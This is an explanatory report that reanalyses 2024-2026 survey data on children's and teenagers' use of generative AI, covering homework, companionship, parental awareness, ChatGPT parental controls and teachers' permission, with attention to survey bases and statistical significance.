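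The figures for single years of age are rough. If the 1,211 respondents were spread evenly over nine years of age, only about 135 were nine-year-olds, and the margin of error on their 36 percent figure is at least 8 points either way. The steady rise with age is more reliable than the difference between any two consecutive ages. The minimum age doesn't seem to make much difference, since about half of children have used a chatbot before they reach it.

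The AI census gives much higher figures for the same ages: 81 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds used or interacted with AI, and 17 percent did so daily. The gap between the two censuses is 32 points for these children, compared with about 13 for teenagers, which suggests that younger children encounter AI more often through search results and school than by opening a chatbot in their free time. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet. But 58 percent had used a chatbot somewhere, so search summaries are only part of the explanation.

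These surveys can't show how fast use among younger children has grown, because there is no 2024 figure for this age group. Common Sense Media plans to repeat the AI census with new groups of children in the coming years. If it keeps the question and the definition the same, readers will be able to calculate the change from one census to the next.

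## Reading the list of uses and the differences between groups

Ipsos showed the 763 teens who had used generative AI a list of 14 activities and asked which ones they had ever used it for. The 693 parents who had used it saw a similar list, which left out homework and boredom and added learning a new skill, which 22 percent of them selected.

| Activity | Teen users | All teens (approximate) | Parent users |
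|---|---|---|---|
| Help with homework | 53% | 37% | not asked |
| Relieving boredom | 42% | 29% | not asked |
| Translating between languages | 41% | 29% | 39% |
| Brainstorming ideas | 38% | 27% | 27% |
| Writing a document or email | 35% | 25% | 37% |
| Creating a new image or video | 33% | 23% | 24% |
| Summarising information | 33% | 23% | 30% |
| Making content as a joke or to tease someone | 19% | 13% | 10% |
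| Advice on a personal issue | 18% | 13% | 17% |
| Planning an activity | 16% | 11% | 19% |
| Keeping the user company | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Health advice | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| New content from a person's voice or image | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| Writing code or creating an app | 12% | 8% | 12% |

Madden and colleagues give the figures for users. The figures in the "all teens" column are the teen users' figures multiplied by 0.70, because 70 percent of teens were users. The teen users' shares add up to 381 percent, so the average teen user had done nearly four of the 14 things at least once. The question didn't measure how often they did each one.

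The earlier question about tools provides a check on one row: 34 percent of all teens, or 49 percent of users, said they had used an image generator. Yet only 33 percent of users reported creating a new image or video. Some of the others may have used Photoshop's AI features to alter an existing photo, and some may have rushed one of the questions. Since two answers that should roughly agree differ by 16 points, it isn't worth ranking activities that are only a few points apart.

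### The missing base in the homework figure

Of the 70 percent of teens who used AI, 53 percent used it for homework, or about 37 percent of all teens (0.53 × 0.70). The most common mistake in reading this list is to report the 53 percent as a share of all teens. The 37 percent figure fits well with the 40 percent who said yes when Ipsos asked all teens a separate question about school assignments.

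Madden and colleagues label the base correctly above their table, but in the text they write that up to half "of all teens" do these activities. Common Sense Media left the base out of its press release, which gives 53 percent of "teens" for homework help and, in the next bullet point, 40 percent of teens for school assignments. Readers of the release can't tell why two figures for nearly the same thing differ by 13 points.

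News organisations reported the homework figure differently. NewsNation's *Most teens use AI with little oversight* listed 53 percent for homework directly below 56 percent for AI-supported search, although only the search figure is a share of all teens. Deseret News (2024) correctly reported homework use as 4 in 10 of all teens and 53 percent of those who use AI. Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* avoided the problem by calling homework the most common use without giving a percentage.

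The mistake matters more now that there are later figures to compare. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reports Pew's finding from autumn 2025 that 54 percent of teens used AI for schoolwork. Pew's figure is a share of all teens, so it should be compared with 37 or 40 percent, which shows that use rose considerably. Comparing it with 53 percent would wrongly suggest that use had not changed in eighteen months.

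### Personal uses, and where parents differ

Apart from relieving boredom, personal uses were much less common than school-related ones. About one teen in eight had asked AI for advice on a personal issue, and about one in ten had used it for company or for health advice.

Two of the items are too broad to support alarming conclusions. "New content from a person's voice or image" covers both a fake video of a classmate and a cartoon made from a selfie, so the 12 percent figure doesn't measure how many teens had made deepfakes. The item on jokes and teasing likewise combines harmless fun with bullying.

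Parents who used AI used it for much the same things as teens. Only health advice was significantly more common among parents (20 percent, against 14 percent of teens). Teens were more likely to have used AI for company, brainstorming, making images or video, and jokes. The largest gap in proportion was in using it for company (15 percent of teens, against 7 percent of parents).

### Differences by race and ethnicity

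Madden and colleagues report that Black and Latino teens used AI for a wider variety of activities than White teens did. The table below lists the eleven activities on which at least two of the groups differed significantly. The groups did not differ significantly in using AI to relieve boredom, brainstorm or summarise.

| Activity, as a share of users | White | Black | Latino | Significant differences |
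|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 47% | 59% | 57% | Black–White |
| Translation | 37% | 31% | 53% | Latino–White, Latino–Black |
| Document or email | 29% | 39% | 41% | Latino–White |
| New image or video | 27% | 32% | 43% | Latino–White |
| Joke or teasing | 15% | 24% | 24% | Black–White, Latino–White |
| Personal advice | 14% | 25% | 22% | Black–White |
| Planning an activity | 10% | 24% | 22% | Black–White, Latino–White |
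| Company | 11% | 26% | 18% | Black–White, Latino–White |
| Health advice | 8% | 16% | 22% | Black–White, Latino–White |
| Voice or image content | 9% | 20% | 17% | Black–White, Latino–White |
| Code or app | 7% | 17% | 12% | Black–White, Black–Latino |

The information in the last column comes from small letters beside the percentages in the original report. Two groups that share a letter do not differ significantly. For homework, White users have an "a", Black users a "b" and Latino users "ab", so only the Black and White figures differ significantly.

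Madden and colleagues tested each difference at the 5 percent level. At that level, a test will flag a difference about one time in twenty even when the groups are the same. Comparing three groups takes three tests per activity, so 14 activities make 42 tests, and about two of them (42 × 0.05 = 2.1) would come out significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴², or 88 percent. They are not independent, because the same teens answered all 14 items, so false alarms would tend to cluster, but the expected number is still about two. The report mentions no correction for multiple tests.

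It has far more than two significant differences, though; it has 18. Sixteen of them are between White users and one of the other groups, and White users have the lower figure in all 16. If these differences were due to chance, some would have gone the other way. Adding up each group's 14 shares gives the same result in a single comparison. The average White user had done 3.2 of the activities, compared with 4.2 for the average Black user and 4.6 for the average Latino user. The general pattern is therefore much more reliable than any one row.

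(One of the 18 is probably a misprint. The letters mark the 17 and 12 percent for coding among Black and Latino users as significantly different, but a 5-point gap between groups of about 200 is well within chance, and the text doesn't mention it.)

For single rows, a stricter test helps. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which here leaves about 0.12 percent for each. The report doesn't give the number of users in each group, but there were probably about 180 Black, 220 Latino and 300 White users. With those numbers and the design effect of the whole sample, a gap has to reach about 12 to 14 points for the rarer activities, and 17 or 18 for the commonest, to pass. Four do:

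- translation, Latino against Black users (22 points)
- company, Black against White users (15 points)
- health advice, Latino against White users (14 points)
- planning an activity, Black against White users (14 points, and only just)

The gaps between Latino and White users in using AI for translation and for making images, both 16 points, are slightly below the threshold. The 7-point gap in using it for company is far below it.

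### Explanations other than chance

A gap that passes the strict test may still have a cause other than race or ethnicity. Madden and colleagues compare groups on one trait at a time and do not adjust the racial differences for income or the language spoken at home. Translation is the clearest case, because many Latino teens have relatives who speak Spanish. Fifty-one percent of Latino teens' parents also used AI for translation, compared with 34 percent of Black teens' parents and 32 percent of White teens' parents. A comparison of only bilingual families might show no ethnic difference.

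Income probably explains less. Among users from families earning under $75,000 a year, 18 percent had used AI to keep them company, compared with 11 percent of those from families earning more. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of Black users and 35 percent of White users came from the lower-income group, income would account for 0.25 × 7, or less than 2 points, of the 15-percentage-point gap between Black and White users. A finer adjustment than these two broad income bands could explain more.

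The opt-in respondents are a bigger worry because they could distort the Black and Latino figures by about 4 points. For the share of users who use generative AI for company, that is about a quarter of the gap between Black and White users and more than half of the gap between Latino and White users.

The spring 2026 AI census best addresses that worry, because SSRS recruits its panel members at random. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern there among users aged 9 to 17. Sixty-three percent of Black users, 62 percent of Latino users and 51 percent of White users used AI for health information or advice. Fifty-two percent of Black users, 48 percent of Latino users and 35 percent of White users used it to practise conversations or social skills. The wider range of uses among Black and Latino young people therefore seems real.

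The differences between groups are less certain for emotional uses. In 2026, 37 percent of Black users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, almost the same as the 35 percent of White users, while the Latino figure was 45 percent. Discussing feelings isn't the same as keeping company, so this doesn't refute the 2024 gap. But the 26 percent of Black users who used AI for company in 2024 is a result from one question in one survey, which is weak evidence of special emotional reliance on AI.

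### Age, gender and income

Use differed by age only for the kinds of tasks that schools set. Users aged 15 to 18 were more likely than those aged 13 and 14 to brainstorm (44 percent against 27), write documents or emails (39 against 27) and summarise (37 against 26). Three significant results in 14 tests is more than chance would usually produce, all three involve similar tasks, and the brainstorming gap is large enough to pass a strict significance test. Personal uses hardly varied with age, and 18 percent of both groups had asked for personal advice.

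The gender differences are weaker. Girls were more likely to have used AI for company (17 percent versus 11), and boys were more likely to have used it for coding (16 percent versus 9). With 14 tests, chance alone would produce two or more statistically significant results about one time in seven. In the 2026 census, 37 percent of both boys and girls who used AI had discussed their feelings or problems with it, which doesn't support the idea that girls confide in AI more.

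Madden and colleagues report four differences by family income among teens but no full table. Users from families earning $75,000 or more were more likely to have written a document or email with AI (38 percent versus 29 percent). Those from families earning less were more likely to have made images or video (38 versus 29), planned an activity (20 versus 11) and used AI for companionship.

This last pattern was much stronger two years later. In the 2026 census, 49 percent of users from households earning under $50,000 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 35 percent in the middle income band and 28 percent in households earning $100,000 or more. For practising conversations, the shares were 54, 40 and 30 percent. Entertainment use did not show this decline with income. These income gaps are wider than the racial gaps in the same survey, so reporting only the racial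 gaps leaves out the larger differences. The census doesn't adjust the income gaps for race or the racial gaps for income.

### AI companions since 2024

The 2024 survey had one item on using AI for company. A year later, Common Sense Media ran a whole survey on AI companions, reported in Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), NORC surveyed 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025, 719 from its probability panel and 341 from an opt-in panel. Opt-in respondents made up about a third of the sample, compared with 11 percent in 2024.

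The headline finding was that 72 percent of teens had used a companion at least once. Fifty-two percent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 percent daily. The 72 percent figure surprised even Robb, who told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot*, that some teens might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

Robb and Mann's question about purposes is more informative. Thirty-three percent of all teens used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, including 18 percent who practised conversation, 12 percent who sought emotional or mental health support, 9 percent who had the AI as a friend and 8 percent who used it romantically or to flirt. In 2024, about 11 percent of all teens had used AI for company and 13 percent for personal advice. The questions differ, but the closest items show little sign of the sharp rise that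 the 72 percent figure suggests.

Klein presented the 33 percent as a share of companion users, but it is a share of all teens and would be about 46 percent of users. She also wrote that about one in three users found companions more satisfying than real-life friends, but only 10 percent of all teens chose "more satisfying", while another 21 percent chose "about the same". Robb and Mann asked all the teens that question, including the 28 percent who had never used a companion and had nothing to compare.

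Questions put only to the 758 users support firmer conclusions. A third of these users, or about 24 percent of all teens, had at least once discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Half of that third had done so only once or twice. Eighty percent of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6 percent spent less.

### Emotional support and mental health in 2026

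By spring 2026, 37 percent of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32 percent of everyone that age. Among users aged 16 and 17, the share was 48 percent. Most did so rarely, but 13 percent of users did so at least weekly. When asked whom they would turn to first about their feelings, 5 percent of all respondents chose a chatbot, 32 percent a friend and 56 percent a trusted adult. Pew Research Center found that only 18 percent of parents were comfortable with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

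Use of AI for health questions seems to have grown the most. In 2024, 14 percent of teen users had sought health advice from AI. In 2026, the share was 60 percent of users aged 13 to 15 and 75 percent of those aged 16 and 17. The 2026 survey question covered "information or advice about your health or body", so looking up a rash would count, and teens rated how often they did this instead of ticking uses on a list. These changes must account for some of the increase, but they could hardly account for all of a fourfold rise.

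The census also found that 54 percent of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media says this can't show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. Age could also contribute, because older teens use AI more and may be lonelier.

A larger survey from October 2026 has the same limit. The JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 at schools across the United States. Chatterjee reports that 90 percent had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also either as a companion or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of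 research, told Chatterjee that the data don't show which came first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who took no part in the survey, thinks struggling children may seek out AI and AI may then make things worse, but she was describing preliminary data.

The "nearly two-thirds" figure is much higher than the census's 37 percent, probably because the category is wider. One 17-year-old told Chatterjee that when she feels overwhelmed she has a chatbot put her tasks in order, which is use under stress but not what most people would call emotional support.

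### Frequent use and little enjoyment

Many teens use AI, but few enjoy it very much. In the October 2026 media census, 11 percent of teens who used AI in their free time enjoyed it "a lot", as did 15 percent of users aged 9 to 12. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any kind of screen media in the census. When young people named the one platform they couldn't live without, 4 percent chose ChatGPT, while 32 percent of teens and 66 percent of the younger children chose YouTube.

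The Institute offers two explanations. Young people may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine or a word processor, and so not expect to love it. Or they may have mixed feelings about using it, which spoil the experience. The 2025 survey on AI companions gives the first explanation some support, since 46 percent of its teen respondents saw companions as a tool or program.

The spring census complicates the tool explanation, because 89 percent of AI users had used it for entertainment "or just for fun", more than for schoolwork. That result is compatible with the 11 percent who enjoyed AI "a lot" if much of the fun was slight, such as making a silly picture or filling a few minutes of a dull afternoon. The 42 percent of users who turned to AI out of boredom in 2024 may have been doing the same. The 11 percent also leaves out anyone who enjoyed AI moderately.

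## Measuring what parents know

Ipsos asked parents whether their teen had used generative AI. Because it surveyed parents and teens in pairs, Madden and colleagues could check each parent's answer against the teen's.

Separate surveys of teens and parents could not have measured how many parents knew about their own teen's AI use. In 2024, 70 of every 100 teens had used generative AI, and 28 of every 100 parents said their teen had. Those totals don't show which parents said yes. If all 28 were parents of users, 40 percent of users' parents knew (28 ÷ 70). But all 28 could also have been parents of the 30 teens who had never used it, in which case no user's parent knew. If half of teens had used AI and half of parents said yes, the totals would match even if every parent was wrong.

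When parents' answers were matched with their own teen's, 37 percent of parents whose teen reported using at least one kind of generative AI tool said the teen had used generative AI, 23 percent said the teen had not, and 39 percent were not sure. The margin of error on the 37 percent is about 4 points either way. Among all parents, including those whose teen had never used generative AI, 28 percent said their teen had used it, 31 percent said their teen had not, and 40 percent were not sure.

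### One hundred families

These two sets of percentages can be used to estimate the breakdown of every 100 families. Multiplying the first set by 0.70 gives the families in which the teen had used AI, and subtracting those results from the second set gives the families in which the teen had not.

| | Parent says yes | Parent says no | Parent not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen has used generative AI (70) | 26 | 16 | 27 |
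| Teen has not (30) | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| All families | 28 | 31 | 40 |

(The top row adds up to 69 because the published percentages add up to 99.)

In about 26 families, the teen had used AI and the parent knew. In about 44, the teen had used it but the parent was wrong or unsure. In about 2, the parent said the teen had used it and the teen said they hadn't, though because of rounding the true number could be 1 or 3.

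Parents who said their teen had used AI were right in 26 of 28 cases. Parents who said their teen had not used it were right in only 15 of 31 cases, so their teens were about as likely to have used AI as not. Among parents who were unsure, 27 of 40 (68 percent) had a teen who had used it, almost the same as the share among all teens.

In the table, the teen's answer counts as the truth, but it may be wrong. In the 2 families where only the parent said yes, the teen may have been hiding their AI use, or the parent may have mistaken another program for AI.

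Parents' beliefs about whether their teens had used AI also varied by the teen's gender and age, though overall use hardly differed by either. Among parents of boys, 33 percent said their child had used AI, compared with 24 percent of parents of girls. The figure was 31 percent among parents of teens aged 15 to 18 and 23 percent among parents of those aged 13 and 14. Boys and older teens may talk about their use more, or parents may have been guessing from what they expect of these groups.

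### Were parents "in the dark"?

Madden and colleagues report this finding under the heading "Most parents are in the dark about their child's generative AI use". Among parents whose children had used generative AI, 62 percent did not know it. Most of those parents were unsure, and only 23 percent of all the users' parents wrongly believed their child had not used it.

This difference matters when planning advice for families. Parents who are unsure whether their teen has used AI know they have something to find out, and may only need a reason to ask. Those who are confident that their teen has never used it see no reason to ask and probably won't read a leaflet about it either.

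The wording of the questions probably made the gap look wider than it was. Ipsos asked teens about four kinds of tool, including AI-supported search, with named examples, but asked parents only whether, as far as they knew, their teen had ever used "generative AI". A mother whose son had once used Bing for a history project could have honestly answered no, even though the survey counted him as a user. Parents did see the four kinds of tool in a question about their own use, so the difference in wording would matter less if that question came first.

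Search can't explain the whole gap, however. Of every 100 teens, 51 had used a chatbot. Even if all 26 parents who knew had a child in that group, they would make up only 51 percent of chatbot users' parents, so at least about half of those parents still did not say yes. This calculation doesn't account for parents' unfamiliarity with the term "generative AI." Eighty-seven percent of parents had heard at least "a little" about it, but some of them may not have known that ChatGPT is an example, and so may have answered "not sure" even after watching their teen use it.

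### Which parents had talked about it

Forty-five percent of parents had talked with their teen about generative AI, and 49 percent had not. Fifty-two percent of parents with a college degree had talked with their teen about it, compared with 37 percent of other parents.

Part of that 15-point difference may be because teens with a college-educated parent were more likely to use AI, so their families had more to talk about. But the difference in teens' use was only 8 points, or 12 for chatbots. Parents with degrees may also have come across AI more often at work.

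Parents could talk about AI with their teen without finding out whether the teen used it. Of every 100 parents, 45 had discussed AI with their teen, but only 28 said their teen had used it, so at least 17 had discussed it without saying that their teen had used it. Some of these parents were right, because their teen had never used AI. Others may have talked about robots taking jobs or a story in the news without asking whether their teen had used AI.

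### What parents knew by late 2025

Pew Research Center's survey of parent-teen pairs in autumn 2025 suggests that parents had become considerably more aware of their teens' AI use. Sixty-four percent of teens used AI chatbots, and 51 percent of parents thought their teen did, compared with only 28 percent in 2024. The gap therefore seems to be shrinking, though Digital Watch's *Parents underestimate how teenagers use AI in daily life* presented it as a growing disconnect. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots*, a digest of a news story in The Hill, reports that over a quarter of Pew's parents were unsure, 18 percent said their teen did not use chatbots, and 4 percent had not heard of them.

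The 13-point gap between 64 and 51 percent is between totals, so it can't be compared with the 37 percent of users' parents who knew in 2024. Anywhere from 23 to 80 percent of users' parents could have known, given those totals. If parents who said yes were right as often as they were in 2024, the figure would be about 74 percent, twice the earlier one. Pew's data could replace this estimate with an exact figure. Some of the improvement must also come from asking about "chatbots", a narrower and more familiar word than "generative AI".

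Pew also asked whether parents had talked with their teen about chatbots, but news accounts of the answer contradict each other. The Hill reported that four in ten parents had, while other coverage said four in ten never had. Pew's own tables are the better source for quoting the figure.

Common Sense Media's spring 2026 AI census asked children a similar question. Forty-four percent of those aged 9 to 17 said that no parent or guardian had talked with them about how to use AI safely. The share was 47 percent at ages 9 to 12 and 43 percent among teens. It was lower among children who used AI (41 percent) than among those who did not (64 percent). Parents may start these talks once they notice their children using AI, or they may have them when they give permission to use it.

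The change from 49 percent in 2024 to 43 percent among teens in 2026 is not reliable evidence of progress, because the two questions differ. In 2024, parents recalled their own conversations, while in 2026, children recalled conversations with any parent or guardian. The 2026 question was also limited to safety, so a talk about cheating might not count. Including all parents makes a yes more likely and restricting the subject makes it less likely, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

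### The March 2026 family poll

Common Sense Media (2026) published a poll of families' attitudes to AI on 9 March 2026, conducted with the polling firms Echelon Insights and Lake Research Partners. The organization's founder, James Steyer, said that children "are using AI more than their parents realize, especially for school". *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) explained that the poll surveyed 1,100 people aged 12 to 17 and, separately, 1,244 parents, in November 2025. The poll can therefore compare parents and teens as groups, but it can't show what any parent knew about their own child.

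The poll's most useful addition is about purposes. *Here are 3 big ways that parents and youth differ on AI*, a summary of coverage of the poll, gives these figures:

| Purpose | Teens who reported it | Parents' view of teens |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 59% | 42% |
| Brainstorming ideas | 35% | 21% |
| Companionship | 8% | 23% |

Parents underestimated how many teens used AI for ordinary purposes and overestimated how many used it for company, the use that worries parents most. But the 8 percent figure for company may be too low, because other surveys found more. In the 2025 survey of AI companions, a third of teens used them for social interaction or relationships. The summary says brainstorming was something teens "mainly" used AI for, and if the poll asked about main uses, teens who occasionally chatted with AI for company would not have mentioned it. Teens may also be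 less willing to admit to using AI for company than for looking things up. Parents were probably wrong about how common company was as a main use, but their guess may be closer for occasional use.

In *What kids and families think about AI across the EU*, Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026) ran the same survey in Europe. Common Sense Media's spring census cites both surveys as evidence that many parents don't know how their teens use AI.

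The poll also found that parents and teens split in nearly opposite ways on using AI for school assignments. Fifty-two percent of parents considered it unethical and thought it should have consequences, while 32 percent called it innovative and wanted it encouraged. Among teens, 34 percent chose the first view and 52 percent the second.

Each option combines two opinions, so neither fits a parent who thinks that using AI on an essay is wrong but not worth punishing, or acceptable but not innovative. About one in seven teens and one in six parents chose neither. The options also leave out whether the teacher had given permission, which many people would want to know before calling the use of AI unethical.

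From the totals alone, the share of families with a disapproving parent and an approving teen could be anything from 4 to 52 percent, so the result doesn't show that half of families are in conflict. If parents' and teens' views were unrelated, the share would be 27 percent (0.52 × 0.52). Since children often share some of their parents' attitudes, the real share may well be lower.

### Asking about tools by name

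The simplest way for parents to find out whether their teen uses generative AI is to ask. They are more likely to get a full answer if they name ChatGPT, Gemini, Snapchat's My AI and the summaries at the top of Google's results, because interviews for later surveys found that young people don't use the term "generative AI." A teen who says no to "AI" may still use several of these.

What teens use AI for matters as much as which products they use. *Parenting in the age of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests asking whether teens use AI for homework and also ask it personal questions, and what excites or scares them about it. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) recommends discussing how the products are designed, why companies built them that way and how they make children feel.

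Parents who wait for a child to bring up a problem may not hear about it. In the spring 2026 census, 17 percent of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Of those children, 33 percent had told a trusted adult the last time it happened, 53 percent had not, and the rest preferred not to say. About 140 children answered, so the 33 percent could be off by 10 points, but even at the top of that range, fewer than half reported telling a trusted adult.

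There is little evidence that such conversations change what teens do. *Conversations Help Young People Navigate AI's Complexities* (2024), an article for parents that Common Sense Media published alongside the 2024 report, presents the benefit as a research finding. But the report's main comparison of teens who had and had not discussed AI concerns discussions in class. A one-time survey also can't show whether talking made teens more careful or careful teens talked more. The case for asking at home rests on the more modest claim that a parent who asks is likely to know more afterwards.

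### Agreeing on uses

A general rule such as "don't use AI to cheat" will not help much if a parent and teen disagree about what counts as cheating, as the March poll suggests many do. Rules about particular uses are harder to misunderstand. Parents can say whether AI may suggest topics for an essay, correct its grammar or write a paragraph, and what happens when a teacher's rule is stricter than the family's.

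The Family Online Safety Institute's *Let's Talk About Generative AI* (2025) has families choose a few questions, think of one family "rule" and finish with a checklist. One question is what the school's rules are and how the teen could check with a teacher, which is useful because many parents have heard nothing from the school. Another is whether the teen would describe AI as a tool, a helper or a person.

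Most parents treat work and personal uses of chatbots differently. Pew Research Center found that roughly six in ten would be comfortable with their teen using chatbots for help with schoolwork, and half with using them to get news. Fewer than a third were comfortable with casual conversation. Emotional support was the only use that a majority rejected, and 12 percent of teens in the same survey had used chatbots for it. Depending on the use, 11 to 23 percent of parents were unsure. Those parents could reasonably ask what their teen does now before deciding.

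No survey described here tested whether families with agreed rules have fewer problems.

### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teen's can set quiet hours, turn off voice mode and manage image generation, and OpenAI sends alerts in some high-risk situations, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*. Parents can also control saved memories and whether OpenAI may use the teen's conversations to improve its models, but they can't read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

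Teens don't need much skill to avoid the controls. Consumer Reports pointed out that ChatGPT notifies parents if a teen unlinks the account, but a teen can open another account with a different email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which helped advise OpenAI on the controls, told the magazine that "savvy teens can easily bypass" them. When the Family Online Safety Institute tested the controls on a simulated teen account in November 2025, it found that settings took effect late, among other weaknesses.

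In August 2026, OpenAI added a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens, including alerts about eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the product before and after the launch and rated it an "unacceptable risk" on 7 October. Klein (2026), in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*, described the problem as a failure to alert parents promptly. The findings in the institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), are more mixed, and some are worse than Klein's summary suggests.

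| Test | Accounts | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | One linked account of a 13-year-old, 990 prompts over several weeks | Two, arriving 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message |
| After the launch | Another linked account of a 13-year-old, 450 prompts | Two, both within the hour |
| New accounts, after the launch | More than a dozen free linked accounts with no history | None |

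OpenAI aims to send alerts within one hour. By that standard, the late alerts came from the older version, and those sent after the launch were on time. The finding from the new accounts is more serious, because no parent account received an alert. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few messages, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour.

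OpenAI disputed the result. It told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and later added this to its help page. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group. Readers need that count most, because the lack of alerts would be damning if ten accounts had been linked long enough but only worrying if two had.

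According to the Institute, alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, not on how serious one message is. That fits the results, but payment could also explain them, since the new accounts were all free and the known alerts came from paid accounts. Finding out which matters would require a test that varied history and payment separately.

The rating at least does not favour the OpenAI Foundation, one of the Institute's funders. OpenAI also saw a draft before publication and could correct factual errors.

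Parents who use the alerts should link the accounts well before they expect to need them, and should not assume that no alert means all is well. If they get an alert, they should talk to their teen promptly, because the alerts in the test did not give the time of the chat and did not repeat as the crisis talk continued.

Controls over homework were easier to get around. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The setting puts "@study" in front of the teen's message, and the teen can delete it. When testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Even with the mode on, ChatGPT often showed a button labelled "Show me the answer".

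All these features also depend on ChatGPT treating the user as a teenager. OpenAI uses software to estimate age from behaviour, but test accounts that the Institute registered as adults did not switch to the teen version over many days, even after testers wrote that they were 13. A parent setting up the controls can start by asking what age the teen gave when signing up and whether they have a second account.

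## Measuring use for schoolwork and teachers' permission

Ipsos asked every teen in the 2024 survey, "Have you ever used generative AI to help with your school assignments?" Forty percent said yes. The 53 percent figure for homework help is a percentage of AI users, not of all teens.

Madden and colleagues found no differences in schoolwork use by age, gender or parents' education. Latino teens were more likely than White teens to have used AI for assignments (45 percent against 36), a gap just large enough to be significant. The gap was wider between teens whose parent was familiar with generative AI (47 percent) and those whose parent was less familiar (28 percent). Some parents may have introduced their children to AI, and others may have learned about it from their children.

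Ipsos then asked the 452 teens who had said yes about the most recent time: "was it with your teacher's permission or not?"

| Most recent use on an assignment | Users for schoolwork | All teens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| With the teacher's permission | 41% | 16% |
| Without the teacher's permission | 46% | 18% |
| Not sure | 12% | 5% |

The second column is the first multiplied by 0.40. The margin of error on the difference between the first two rows is about 10 points, so the survey can't show which group was larger.

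These are shares of teens, not assignments, so a teen who used AI once in the school year counts as much as one who used it every night. If the heaviest users asked permission least often, the share of AI-assisted assignments done without permission was higher than 46 percent. The share of teens who had ever used AI without permission must also be at least the 18 percent who did so the last time they used it.

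### What "without permission" includes

Teens whose teacher had banned AI and teens whose teacher had never mentioned it would both answer "without permission", since neither group had been given permission. Madden and colleagues say in a footnote that they tried to capture teens with neither permission nor a ban through the "not sure" option, but such a teen could be sure that nobody had given permission. An answer such as "my teacher hadn't said either way" would have separated the two groups.

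When Ipsos asked all teens whether their teachers allowed generative AI, 42 percent said their teachers mostly did not, and 7 percent said they mostly did. Another 27 percent said their teachers had not mentioned it, and 23 percent were not sure. Half of teens therefore knew of no general position. If the same was true of those who used AI for assignments, about 20 in every 100 teens would have used it without knowing of a general position, yet only 5 in 100 answered "not sure" about permission.

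The published totals don't show how many of the 18 in 100 were going against a teacher's wishes. Anywhere from none to all of them could have had teachers who mostly did not allow AI. If their teachers were like those of all teens outside the 7 percent, about 8 of the 18 used AI where teachers mostly did not allow it (18 × 42 ÷ 92). That is only an illustration, and Madden and colleagues could calculate the real figure by cross-tabulating the two questions.

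Permission often applied to a particular task. About 16 in 100 teens had permission the last time they used AI for schoolwork, but only 7 in 100 said their teachers mostly allowed it, so at least 9 in 100 had permission without saying their teachers mostly allowed AI. Among 771 teens who answered a question about what their teachers had done, 11 percent said a teacher had suggested using generative AI for homework, and 14 percent said a teacher had asked them to put their writing into an AI tool for help with editing or organising it.

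Whether a teen cheated depends on both what the AI did and what the teacher allowed. A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis before writing a lab report has used AI to help with an assignment, and so has one who hands in a report the chatbot wrote. A student with permission to use AI can still cheat, for example by having it write a whole essay when the teacher allowed it only for suggesting topics. The survey therefore shows that about 18 percent of teens lacked permission the last time they used generative AI on an assignment, but not that 18 percent cheated.

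### Tools used for assignments in 2024

Madden and colleagues report which tools 420 of the 452 teens used for assignments, and don't explain why the other 32 are missing. Of those 420, 63 percent had used a chatbot or text generator, 57 percent AI-supported search, 23 percent an image generator and 13 percent a video generator.

That leaves 37 percent who had done schoolwork with AI but not with a chatbot. Most of them must have used search, and few students would think to ask a teacher's permission to look something up on Bing. Some of the "without permission" answers probably describe only such searches.

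Teens with and without a college-educated parent used AI for school at the same overall rate, but they differed in which tools they used. Among users with a college-educated parent, 71 percent had used a chatbot for assignments and 50 percent had used AI-supported search. Among other users, 55 percent had used a chatbot and 64 percent had used AI-supported search.

### Checking the answers

Of the teens who used AI for assignments, 49 percent said they had checked its output against other sources, 43 percent said they had not, and the rest were unsure. The question was whether they had "ever" done this, so at most 49 percent checked regularly.

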